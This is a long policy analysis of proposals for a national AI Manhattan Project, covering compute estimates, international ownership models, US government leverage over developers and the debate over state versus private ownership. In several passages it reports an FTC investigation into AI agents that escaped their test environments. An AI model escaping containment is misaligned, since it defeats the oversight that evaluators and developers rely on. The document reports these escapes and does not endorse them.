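In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a single national AI project could be. They assumed that the US government would pool American companies' AI chips and spend as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the space programme did at their peaks. They measured the result in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They did not recommend such a project or predict that it would happen.

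The larger of their two budgets is $244 billion a year. This is 0.8% of GDP, their figure for NASA's peak share. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar of its price. Three years of purchases would support a 100-day training run of this size:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

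The 0.8 is the fraction of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with each year's chips giving 30% more computing per dollar. The 8.64 million is the number of seconds in 100 days. The 0.4 allows for chips reaching only 40% of their theoretical speed during training, and the final 2 accounts for the chips working twice as fast with less precise numbers.

Berg and Ho then checked the result by projecting Nvidia's sales to American customers, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for around 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two results. It is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest model known in mid-2025. They thought a national project could complete a training run of this size by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the existing trend.

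The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts of power, compared with New York City's average of 5.7. This estimate depends heavily on chips becoming more efficient, since 27 million actual H100s would draw about 34 gigawatts at full load. Power stations above 3 gigawatts have usually taken around five years to build. But the United States was already planning to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and Berg and Ho expected that the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project priority. They were more worried that a war over Taiwan would cut off chips, that buying on this scale would raise prices, and that developers would need time for test runs however much money they had.

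Nobody started the project, so the forecast for 2027 will not be tested. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4 and used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Berg and Ho's run would be 400 times larger. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate companies would reach 2 × 10²⁹ operations in about 2029.

Some of the best current models used even less compute than Grok 4. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, based on data that Anthropic's chief science officer published in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A commenter on the Shortform thinks the largest probably used more. A total of 10²⁶ operations is only about five times GPT-4's, yet these models are far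 more capable. Developers have evidently gained a great deal from better methods, so a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4's compute would be a poor measure of how much better the model would be.

Private construction is also catching up with the national project that Berg and Ho imagine. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale training runs a month by the end of 2027. With the lower-precision arithmetic that Berg and Ho assume, it could do about 1,500 in 100 days, around a sixth of the whole project's total.

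The largest companies together already spend far more than $244 billion a year, so money is also not the constraint it seemed to be. A government could contribute by pooling chips, which Berg and Ho estimate would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, equivalent to about a year of normal growth. Merging the frontier developers would not be enough, because OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates. To pool the rest of America's chips, the government would have to take them from other users.

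### Alternatives to a national project

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, has argued for a public option in AI. A public option gives agencies and researchers an alternative to the companies, but it does not give the state any say over what OpenAI or Google builds. Schmidt's supercomputers would be a public option for computing. Hammond's plan also included a government cloud for training models on sensitive official data, partly as "a hedge against runaway corporate power".

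Other proposals would divide costs and control among countries. The International Center for Future Generations published a plan for a "CERN for AI" in 2024, and MacAskill and Hadshar proposed Intelsat as a model in 2025. Bostrom compares these two approaches and an American Manhattan Project for AI with his own proposal, Open Global Investment.

Under Open Global Investment, one or more companies would develop AGI under the host government's rules, and people and governments around the world could buy shares. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The host, presumably the United States, could still block a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special punitive taxes on it or force out foreign shareholders. To make these promises credible, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. Foreign governments could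 also hold cryptographic keys to the data centres in the United States, so that those centres would stop working if enough of these governments withheld approval. Bostrom considers the present system a rough approximation of this model, since many AI companies and their suppliers already have outside shareholders.

Bostrom expects a CERN for AGI to be fairer to other countries than an American project, and perhaps more acceptable to the great powers. But it would need a great deal of public money and a treaty that would take a long time to negotiate. Theft of its secrets would also be hard to prevent, because its staff would come from many countries and some would perhaps have diplomatic protection. CERN does not have this problem, because results in fundamental physics are not secret.

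Intelsat is closer to Bostrom's model because its member countries earned a return on their investment. But Bostrom also wants private shareholders, because he thinks influential people would resist the seizure of a company they partly owned. Other countries might still prefer a project like Intelsat, since they could avoid American tax on their share of the profits and an official collaboration might seem more legitimate than a foreign corporation. None of the four models would prevent competing projects by itself. The Soviet Union and its allies, for example, responded to Intelsat by setting up Intersputnik.

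Bostrom supports the claim to fairness with a calculation using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for stock ownership worldwide. For a nationalised US project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, because 95.8% of the world's people would have none. The two figures are close, but the systems leave out different people. Stock ownership excludes people without savings in every country, while a nationalised project excludes foreigners but gives poor Americans the same vote as rich ones. Bostrom is still right that a national project would leave out nearly all of humanity, and the American plans offer other countries little beyond a coalition of allies.

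Open Global Investment also conflicts with the security plans. Bostrom would put data centres abroad to protect the company from its own government, while Harris and Harris would put them in the American interior to guard against China. A government that regarded AGI as a weapon would probably not let other countries switch it off.

### What the American plans leave open

The American plans give more detail about what to build than about who would own or control it.

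| Plan | Pays | Owns | Operates | Decides on use | Would build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2023 | State, for secure sites and research | State owns the sites; models not stated | Companies, under official oversight | Officials, for risky training; release not stated | Advanced models for safety research |
| Schmidt, 2024 | State | State | Agencies | Agencies | AI supercomputers |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Congress | Perhaps a joint venture | Merged companies | Government | Superintelligence |
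| US-China commission, 2024 | Congress | Not stated | Contractors | Not stated | AGI |
| Gladstone AI, 2025 | Investors; state for security and oversight | Not stated | Companies, under the Energy Department | Not settled | Superintelligence |
| Laye, 2025 | Companies; state for some research | Companies | Companies | Companies; state manages disclosure | Automated AI research |
| Pham, 2026 | Companies and state | Not stated | Industry-led consortium | Board with a private majority | Infrastructure and shared research |

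The most important gap in these proposals is the lack of clear rules for releasing a finished model. Hammond's tiers cover a model's training but not what happens to it afterwards. Aschenbrenner would let companies develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed, but does not say who would decide that it had. Under the commission's plan, a contractor could finish an AGI system before anyone had settled whether the company, the defence secretary or the president could put it on sale.

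Harris and Harris take the problem seriously but mostly list questions. They ask how many people should have to approve a major decision, which decisions count as major, and how to check the instructions people give the most dangerous models. They look to nuclear command for ideas and note that base commanders or similar officers can have authority to launch in some circumstances. But they point out that someone operating a nuclear weapon chooses little more than where to aim and whether to fire. A person with a superintelligent model could ask it for almost anything, so approving its use once would not be enough.

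The merger plans also give little detail on the companies' existing business. Hundreds of millions of people use their models, and somebody would have to decide whether those products stayed on sale, who could improve them, and what shareholders would receive if nobody could. It is equally unclear when a project would end. The commission defines AGI but gives no test for it, and Situational Awareness gives no criterion for deciding when the world is stable enough for private development to resume. Of the seven proposals, only Pham's consortium, which would not build AGI, has an expiry date.

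## How much control do governments already have over AI developers?

The US government has not merged the leading AI companies or taken one over. But it runs an AI research programme that officials liken to the Manhattan Project, and six companies have signed a voluntary safety agreement with the president. It can also use emergency powers that Congress created for wars and shortages, and its influence as an important customer.

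### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. He told the energy secretary to build a "cooperative system for research" with companies and universities, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The goal is to double America's scientific productivity. All 17 of the Department of Energy's national laboratories take part, according to its *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). Researchers will share a platform with supercomputers, AI agents and models from industry partners.

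Carl Coe, the Department of Energy's chief of staff, called the Genesis Mission "on par with" the Manhattan Project and Apollo. Its laboratories include Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, which the Manhattan Project created, but Genesis spreads its money over many small projects instead of concentrating it on one goal. The department chose the first 278 in July 2026 from about 5,000 submissions. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest is a three-year, $60 million project at Idaho National Laboratory, which aims to halve both the time needed to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of running one. Others deal with rare-earth metals, nuclear waste and space weather. Later additions brought the first-year total to 297, the department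 reports.

The July round had $293 million available, or just over $1 million per project. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spend $293 million on capital investment in about three hours. The department could still cancel a selected project's award during negotiations. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) describes an earlier round that paid for a scientific cloud service, a consortium to build AI models for science, and 14 projects in robotics and automated laboratories.

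The White House puts total federal commitments to Genesis at $5 billion, according to Nuclear News' *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects* (2026), or roughly 15% of what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. A White House commitment is not an appropriation, which only Congress can make. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that by the programme's first anniversary, its director, Darío Gil, had been pressing Congress for additional funding for months.

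Genesis trains AI models, but not to compete with those of OpenAI or Google. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood quotes the order's plan to "train scientific foundation models" on federal datasets and to create agents that test hypotheses. The first openly released model, Genesis-Science-1, is a partnership with the American company Arcee AI, which will find the computing power and train the model, while government scientists supply material and test the results. Genesis is more a customer of the AI industry than a rival to it, and it gives the state no say over what frontier developers build.

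### Voluntary oversight

The government's access to unreleased models also depends on the companies' consent. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with several leading developers to examine their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Trump was due to sign an order formalising such reviews later that month, but cancelled the event. He told reporters that he did not want to endanger the United States' lead over China, Fortune (2026) reported. He later signed a revised order without a ceremony. It allows 30 days for a review, down from 90 in the draft, according to PPC Land. Companies take part voluntarily, and the order does not give officials the power to block a model's release.

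The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, calls for companies to police themselves. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump signed it along with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

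The accord fits on one page, plus another for signatures. It calls for four layers of checks at any company that trains and deploys frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it hacks into outside systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

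These are sensible measures, and banks have used similar layers for years. But the accord has no penalties or timeline, and the state performs none of the checks. Its chief architect was Mark Zuckerberg, whose company is one of those it covers. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Vice President JD Vance said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them, as reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

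Days later, Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. The name follows another order of 29 September, in which Trump told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, Stan (2026) writes that the Force began with "no statutory authority, no budget and no place in government".

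The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on risks to computer security and infrastructure, biological risks, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *Exclusive: White House’s AI task force gets to work*). They did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to set up a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar incidents. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate late notification (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), but the Force cannot impose penalties itself.

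The Force's members have more power in their regular jobs. Ferguson's FTC can legally compel companies to produce documents, and it has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their test environments.

### Making AI a state monopoly

A president who wanted to take over frontier AI development, not just monitor it, would need much stronger legal authority. Congress has granted such authority for one technology, atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's plants to a civilian commission and made that commission the only lawful owner of fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors. Private companies could still run the plants, but only as contractors. The Act also barred patents on inventions useful only for making such material or atomic weapons. It treated information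 about both as secret from the moment of its creation, even if the person who produced it had never worked for the government. Congress later loosened this monopoly, allowing companies to own reactors under licence in 1954 and to own the fuel in 1964.

A similar Act for AI would be legally possible but much more disruptive. In 1946 the state had paid for almost everything it was about to monopolise, and there was no civilian nuclear industry to close. Today shareholders own the data centres and the model weights, and businesses everywhere use the products.

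The Act's secrecy rules proved hard to enforce even for nuclear weapons. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

### Directing companies without owning them

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the power that advocates of a national AI project mention most often. Congress passed it at the start of the Korean War and has to renew most of it periodically. Its main powers work in different ways:

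- Under the priorities power, the government can make a company accept a contract that national defence requires and fill it before other orders. It can also direct the distribution of scarce materials and services.
- The government can lend money, buy goods or promise future purchases to persuade industry to build more capacity.
- The government can demand information about an industry.

The priorities power works well for chips, turbines and electrical equipment, because the government can have its orders filled before others. Its use on AI models is less certain. The regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply. A developer could argue that a model without its usual safeguards is a different product from the one it sells, and that the power to have orders filled first does not let the government change the product. The government could reply that the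 model is the same and only the terms of sale have changed. The Act's wording is broad enough to give both arguments some support.

In 2023, President Biden used the information power to require developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of safety tests. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A president can therefore quickly impose reporting requirements or remove a predecessor's.

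The Act no longer allows outright seizure. The 1950 version let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to lapse in 1953.

Governments can also use export controls to limit where companies send their technology, though companies still choose what to make. The US government restricts which advanced chips firms may sell to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025.

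### Paying for what the state takes

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, which courts usually interpret as fair market value. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. At that price, buying Anthropic alone would have cost more than ten times as much as the Manhattan Project in today's money, and Congress would have had to provide the money.

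Model weights probably count as property too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, could claim compensation if regulators disclosed data it had submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but not if it had applied for a licence knowing that officials might use or disclose the data. Licensing is therefore a much cheaper way to gain control than purchase. A government that requires inspections or safety tests as a condition of future approval will usually owe the company nothing, although the company could still claim compensation for a rule that destroyed the value of its business.

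Paying compensation for a takeover would not ensure that the staff stayed, and if the takeover drove researchers away, the state might struggle to improve the model it had acquired.

### Why an executive order would not be enough

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike and he wanted the mills to keep producing. The companies' managers kept running the mills under government orders. The companies sued, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

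Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or from an act of Congress, and that neither authorised the seizure. Congress had considered giving presidents this power in 1947 and decided against it. Truman's role as commander-in-chief did not authorise the seizure either, because the mills were private businesses at home and not part of a battlefield.

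Courts now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by Congress's position on them. The president's authority is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has not addressed the matter, and at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category.

An order to nationalise OpenAI without a new law would face the same test. The government's lawyers would say that AI matters more to national security than steel did in 1952, but Truman lost even though the country was at war and he told the court that soldiers depended on the mills. The lawyers would do better to argue that an existing statute covers AI. *Youngstown* also leaves Congress free to authorise a takeover in advance, as it did in 1943 for factories whose strikes threatened war production.

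The ruling protects a company only if it is willing to sue. Firms that depend on the government for contracts, export licences and permission to connect data centres to the grid may prefer to agree to its requests. A president could use a series of deals, and talks about public stakes in the companies, to get much of what a seizure would bring, and courts might never review them.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

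The Defense Department put this kind of pressure on Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic had held a contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. The contract came with Anthropic's terms of use, which the department wanted to replace with permission for any lawful use. It was seeking the same permission from other AI suppliers.

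Anthropic accepted most military uses but refused two: mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a public statement that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He also thought surveillance law was out of date, because agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and browsing, which AI can assemble into a picture of anyone's life. The department replied that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier could not decide how the military operates. This is a strong argument about who should command the armed forces, but a weaker reason to punish a company that declines a contract, since the department could buy from someone else.

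Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. He threatened to cancel its contract and to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude on the department's terms. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

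Anthropic refused, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, though the Defense Department and others had up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which is meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might use for sabotage. That night, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Defense Department's classified networks. The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to change its terms.

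Anthropic sued in two courts in March, because the department had relied on two different procurement laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one version of the designation. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other version while it considered the case. At that point Anthropic could work with civilian agencies but not on defence contracts.

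The dispute shows how much control a government can have over a developer it does not own. The government could drop Anthropic overnight and try to scare off its other customers, but it did not get Claude on the terms it wanted. Anthropic could refuse those terms because most of its revenue came from private buyers, and the department could do without Anthropic because it had other developers to turn to. In September, Amodei signed Trump's accord at the White House.

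### Direction in China and public computing in Europe

Most Chinese AI companies are private, and some started without a state plan. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund. But the Chinese government has more ways to influence them than the US government has to influence American companies. Since 2023, developers have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many generative AI services to the public, and the content must conform to "core socialist values". The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Chinese companies are also less able than American ones to challenge such demands, because China's courts answer to the Communist Party.

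The Chinese state can also gain control through a small shareholding. In 2021 a government-backed entity bought 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and received one of the subsidiary's three board seats. In 2025 officials told large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, partly to help Chinese chipmakers. An American president could restrict such purchases too, but would need a legal basis and could expect a lawsuit. Chinese firms still choose their products, compete with each other and raise private money, so the state directs them without running a single national project.

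The European Union has more power over the sale of AI than over its development, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Its AI Act applies to companies that put models on the European market, wherever they are based. To build more computing capacity of its own, the EU is planning several "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. Public money would cover part of the cost and private investors most of the rest. Researchers and European companies could train models there without depending on American cloud providers. The plan resembles Schmidt's proposal for government supercomputers, except that private investors would co-own the data centres and expect paying customers. Public funders can attach conditions to the use of the data centres, but not to models that developers train elsewhere.

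## Should powerful AI be owned by the state or by firms?

Governments can regulate AI developers, buy from them and put pressure on them without owning them. An owner can also decide whatever laws and contracts leave open. If a model has passed every required test but some staff are still worried about it, the owner decides whether to release it. The argument over ownership is about who should make these decisions.

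The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. Sitaraman, a law professor, and Pascal, a former White House official, make a milder proposal in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024). They want a public option for computing and models, and want private AI companies to be regulated like utilities.

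On the other side, Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even partial government ownership would damage competition, innovation and free speech. Lockwood objects to Sitaraman and Pascal's plan on more practical grounds in *A critique of the call for public AI*, arguing that the government could not hire or keep the people it would need.

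### Accidents that outsiders pay for

A company that causes an accident may pay only part of the cost, and economists call the rest an externality. Suppose that skipping some tests would save a company $100 million and add a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident costing $2 trillion. The expected cost to society is $200 million, so the company should run the tests. But shareholders cannot lose more than the company is worth. If it is worth $380 billion, as Anthropic was in February 2026, their expected loss is at most $38 million, and skipping the tests is profitable.

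Safety research has a similar problem, because it benefits everyone but the company that pays for it gets only some of the benefit. Sitaraman and Pascal conclude that the private sector invests far too little in it. Lockwood replies that worried employees have left AI companies to found safer ones, and that private investors, not the government, funded them. Anthropic is an example. But its success shows only that some safety work is profitable, not that companies do as much as the people at risk would want.

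A better reply is that the officials running a state laboratory would not pay the $2 trillion either. Voters might punish them afterwards, but foreigners and future generations could not. The externality is a reason to make the decision-maker bear more of the cost, and taxes, regulation and liability can do that to a private company. It is a reason for state ownership only if those tools work badly.

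### Who has the right to decide?

In his 2026 Forever Wars column, *How To Expropriate an Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, Ackerman argues that if AI is as important to national security as its owners say, it is too important to leave to a few billionaires, and only the state is powerful enough to control them. He adds that Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Outsiders cannot see inside the companies, so they cannot tell whether such warnings are honest or meant to impress investors.

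Sitaraman and Pascal make a narrower version of the argument. They argue that public AI would answer to Congress, the courts and the press, and that the government would not have to depend on a few individuals such as Elon Musk, who withheld his Starlink satellite service to prevent a Ukrainian attack. They also worry that a contractor might withhold an important product because its leaders disagreed with government policy. Lockwood asked when a major technology company had ever done this. Anthropic came close when it refused the Defense Department's new terms, but it had not cut off the service.

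Letting a handful of executives make decisions that could affect everyone is hard to defend. But a legislature can forbid a private company to release a model, or make it disclose what it knows, which would address Ackerman's complaint about secrecy. Public ownership doesn't guarantee that voters have a say, either, as most members of Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project even though Congress was funding it.

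Sitaraman and Pascal's plan has the same weakness. They think that if a superintelligent system appears, public employees in a closed, classified facility should be the first to deal with it, because the public could hold them accountable. But classification would keep out the press and most of Congress, which are supposed to hold those employees accountable. The democratic argument is strong on who should decide on the most dangerous uses of AI, but it has much less to do with who should own the data centres.

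### Profit and caution

Sitaraman and Pascal expect companies to release powerful models without enough testing, because companies earn nothing from a model while they test it and a rival may release one first. Lockwood says that nobody he knows in the industry plans to do this with a superintelligence, which would in any case be too expensive to open to everyone. He also thinks the companies' security is at least as good as that of classified data centres. His view of their security is less reassuring now than it was in 2024, because the Federal Trade Commission is investigating how AI agents escaped their test environments.

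Those escapes don't prove that the profit motive was to blame, since public laboratories have accidents too. Ackerman has more direct evidence of a conflict of interest. He reports that Anthropic is promoting a bill under which regulators would block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion of damage. A company that wants to sell models is therefore helping to choose the threshold for blocking them. Ackerman is unfair to describe the bill as permission to harm up to 50 people, because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal.

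States have their own reasons to hurry, including military rivalry and elections. State ownership would remove the pressure from shareholders but leave these other pressures in place or strengthen them.

### Sharing the gains

Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposes that the largest AI companies hand over half their stock to the public. He argues that the public deserves a share because the companies trained their models on humanity's collective intelligence, including its books. Dustin Guastella supports the plan in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and adds that if taxpayers ever bail out the industry, they should get the companies in return.

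Ilya Somin, writing for the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), replies that taking half the stock without compensation would violate the Fifth Amendment. The moral argument is also too broad. Medicines and search engines draw on shared knowledge too, but few people think this entitles the state to half of every drug company. It is also odd to give the whole reward to Americans if the claim rests on humanity's writing.

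A government can share in AI companies' gains without owning any part of them. The 21% US tax on corporate profits already works somewhat like a 21% stake with no votes, and Thierer prefers broad taxes to public ownership. With a tax, the public also doesn't share the losses. Fortune describes a public stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year as "a bailout in a blazer". Anthropic was a partial exception, as it had annualised revenue of nearly $47 billion in May 2026 and was approaching its first profitable quarter. If AI companies become enormously profitable, the public would gain more from shares it already held, but it would first have to accept the risk of losses.

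Other socialists reject nationalization. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that investors fund AI to make workers' knowledge cheaper, and that giving the state half the stock would not change this. A dividend would compensate workers for some lost wages but not for lost bargaining power. A state that depended on the dividend might even want workers replaced faster.

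### Staff, money and speed

Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to hire many more technologists. They expect "a more affordable mission-driven staff" to build public systems and to judge private ones better than today's officials can. Lockwood, who has worked on both government supercomputing and commercial AI, calls this nonsensical. He argues that a competitive salary for a leading AI researcher would exceed the president's $400,000, and that the government would also have to offer a clear mission and a workplace that suits ambitious people. In his experience, the government moves slowly because it works by consensus, and managers can do little about bad employees.

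Congress makes this worse when it fails to pass a budget. Lockwood worked at a government laboratory during one such failure and kept his salary only because a contractor employed him. A private company would not let a data centre full of AI chips stand idle for days because of a political dispute.

These are good reasons not to staff a frontier laboratory with ordinary civil servants, but they are weaker reasons to oppose public ownership itself. Lockwood himself praises the Department of Energy's arrangement, in which the contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The government could own a frontier laboratory on the same terms and let the contractor set the salaries. Taxpayers would then pay those salaries, and the buildings would still cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

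Sitaraman and Pascal point out that a public laboratory would not have to earn profits for shareholders. That would save money, but taxpayers would bear the losses from failed projects, which shareholders bear in a private firm.

### Would automated research solve the staffing problem?

AI that could do AI research might seem to make Lockwood's objection obsolete, because a government with such a model could run thousands of copies instead of outbidding Google for thousands of people. Sebastien Laye's plan for an Operation Warp Speed aims at roughly this kind of AI.

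But the government would first have to get the model. The companies will probably build it, because they have the researchers now, and they would have little reason to hand over their most valuable asset. A state that started its own laboratory today would face the full staffing problem in the years when it mattered most. Automation helps a government that takes over or licenses a finished model much more than one that wants to build its own.

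If software did the research, the government would also need chips to run the copies. The number of copies would depend on computing power, most of which the companies own, so the government would be short of capital rather than staff.

Some people would still have to choose the goals and check the results. If automation cut the number of researchers a laboratory needed from 1,000 to 50, those 50 would be the people every company most wanted, and a mistake by any of them would matter more. So automated research would weaken the staffing objection without removing it. It would also take away a safeguard, since human researchers can refuse to work on a project they think is wrong.

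### Customers, rivals and officials

Thierer regards markets as a way to find out what works. Nobody knows in advance which companies or methods will succeed, so many firms should try and the bad ones should fail. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, cites confident headlines about the lasting dominance of Yahoo and MySpace. A government that had bought shares in either company would have wanted to protect it from Google or Facebook.

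The best argument for private ownership of most AI is that firms lose customers if they don't fix their models' errors. Customers quickly abandon a model that writes bad code, for example. But this pressure corrects only the errors that customers can see and that affect them. A customer may never learn that a model would also help somebody make a weapon, and would have little reason to leave even after finding out.

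Officials also sometimes use their control of companies for political ends. Thierer quotes the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, on politically motivated interference in state-owned companies and their use for patronage. He also describes how the Trump administration recently used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. With AI, officials might interfere with what a model tells people about politics. A public option carries less of this risk than nationalisation, because users could still choose a private model.

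Thierer's other main examples are about government regulation of private firms, not state ownership. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated airlines' routes and fares, and came to protect the airlines so thoroughly that its own chairman, Alfred Kahn, helped abolish it. The Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters over their coverage. These cases are evidence against the utility-style regulation that Sitaraman and Pascal want. Like the Anthropic dispute, they also show that private ownership does not prevent political interference.

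State ownership would add a conflict of interest. Huddleston and DeHaven warn that a regulator may hesitate to enforce a rule that would reduce the value of the government's shares, and that agencies may buy from the company the government owns. A public laboratory has the same problem even if nobody can buy its shares, because an inspector who closed it would embarrass their own government. Separate agencies would help, but they would still answer to the same president.

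Sitaraman and Pascal recognise some of this danger. They mention the government's surveillance of civil rights leaders and want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI. Lockwood reasonably asks why private AI should not have the same privacy rules.

### A model of public and private ownership

The arguments so far depend on how much goes wrong under each kind of owner. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) presents an economic model of the choice between state and private ownership, with prisons as the main example. In the model, a government that wants a service can either run it or pay a private owner to run it. Either way, a contract covers the basic service and the price, but it cannot cover everything that matters for quality, because nobody can foresee every situation or prove in court how good the service was.

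The manager can put effort into two things:

- Effort *e* goes into cutting costs. It saves c(e), but it lowers quality by b(e).
- Effort *i* goes into improving quality. The improvement is worth β(i), after subtracting what it costs to provide.

Each unit of effort costs the manager 1, so the manager adds effort until one more unit would bring in exactly 1. A prime mark denotes the gain or loss from a little more effort, so c′(e) is the extra saving from slightly more cost-cutting.

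A private owner can cut costs without permission and keep all the savings, while the government bears the loss of quality. But the owner has to negotiate with the government to earn anything from an improvement, and under the model's assumptions they split the gain equally.

A public manager needs the government's approval for both kinds of change, so they negotiate over the saving minus the damage. But the government could replace the manager and still benefit from some of the manager's ideas. The share of the gains that it would lose is λ (lambda), which lies between 0 and 1. The manager receives half of that share, or λ/2. These assumptions lead to the following conditions:

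| | Cost-cutting effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 | β′(i) = 1 |
| Private owner | c′(e) = 1 | ½ β′(i) = 1 |
| Public manager | (λ/2)(c′(e) − b′(e)) = 1 | (λ/2) β′(i) = 1 |

The private owner ignores the damage from cost-cutting, b′(e), and so cuts costs too much. The owner also does too little to improve quality. The public manager does too little to cut costs or improve quality, and improves quality less than the private owner unless λ is 1. Costs are always lower under private ownership, but quality may be better or worse.

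### A numerical example

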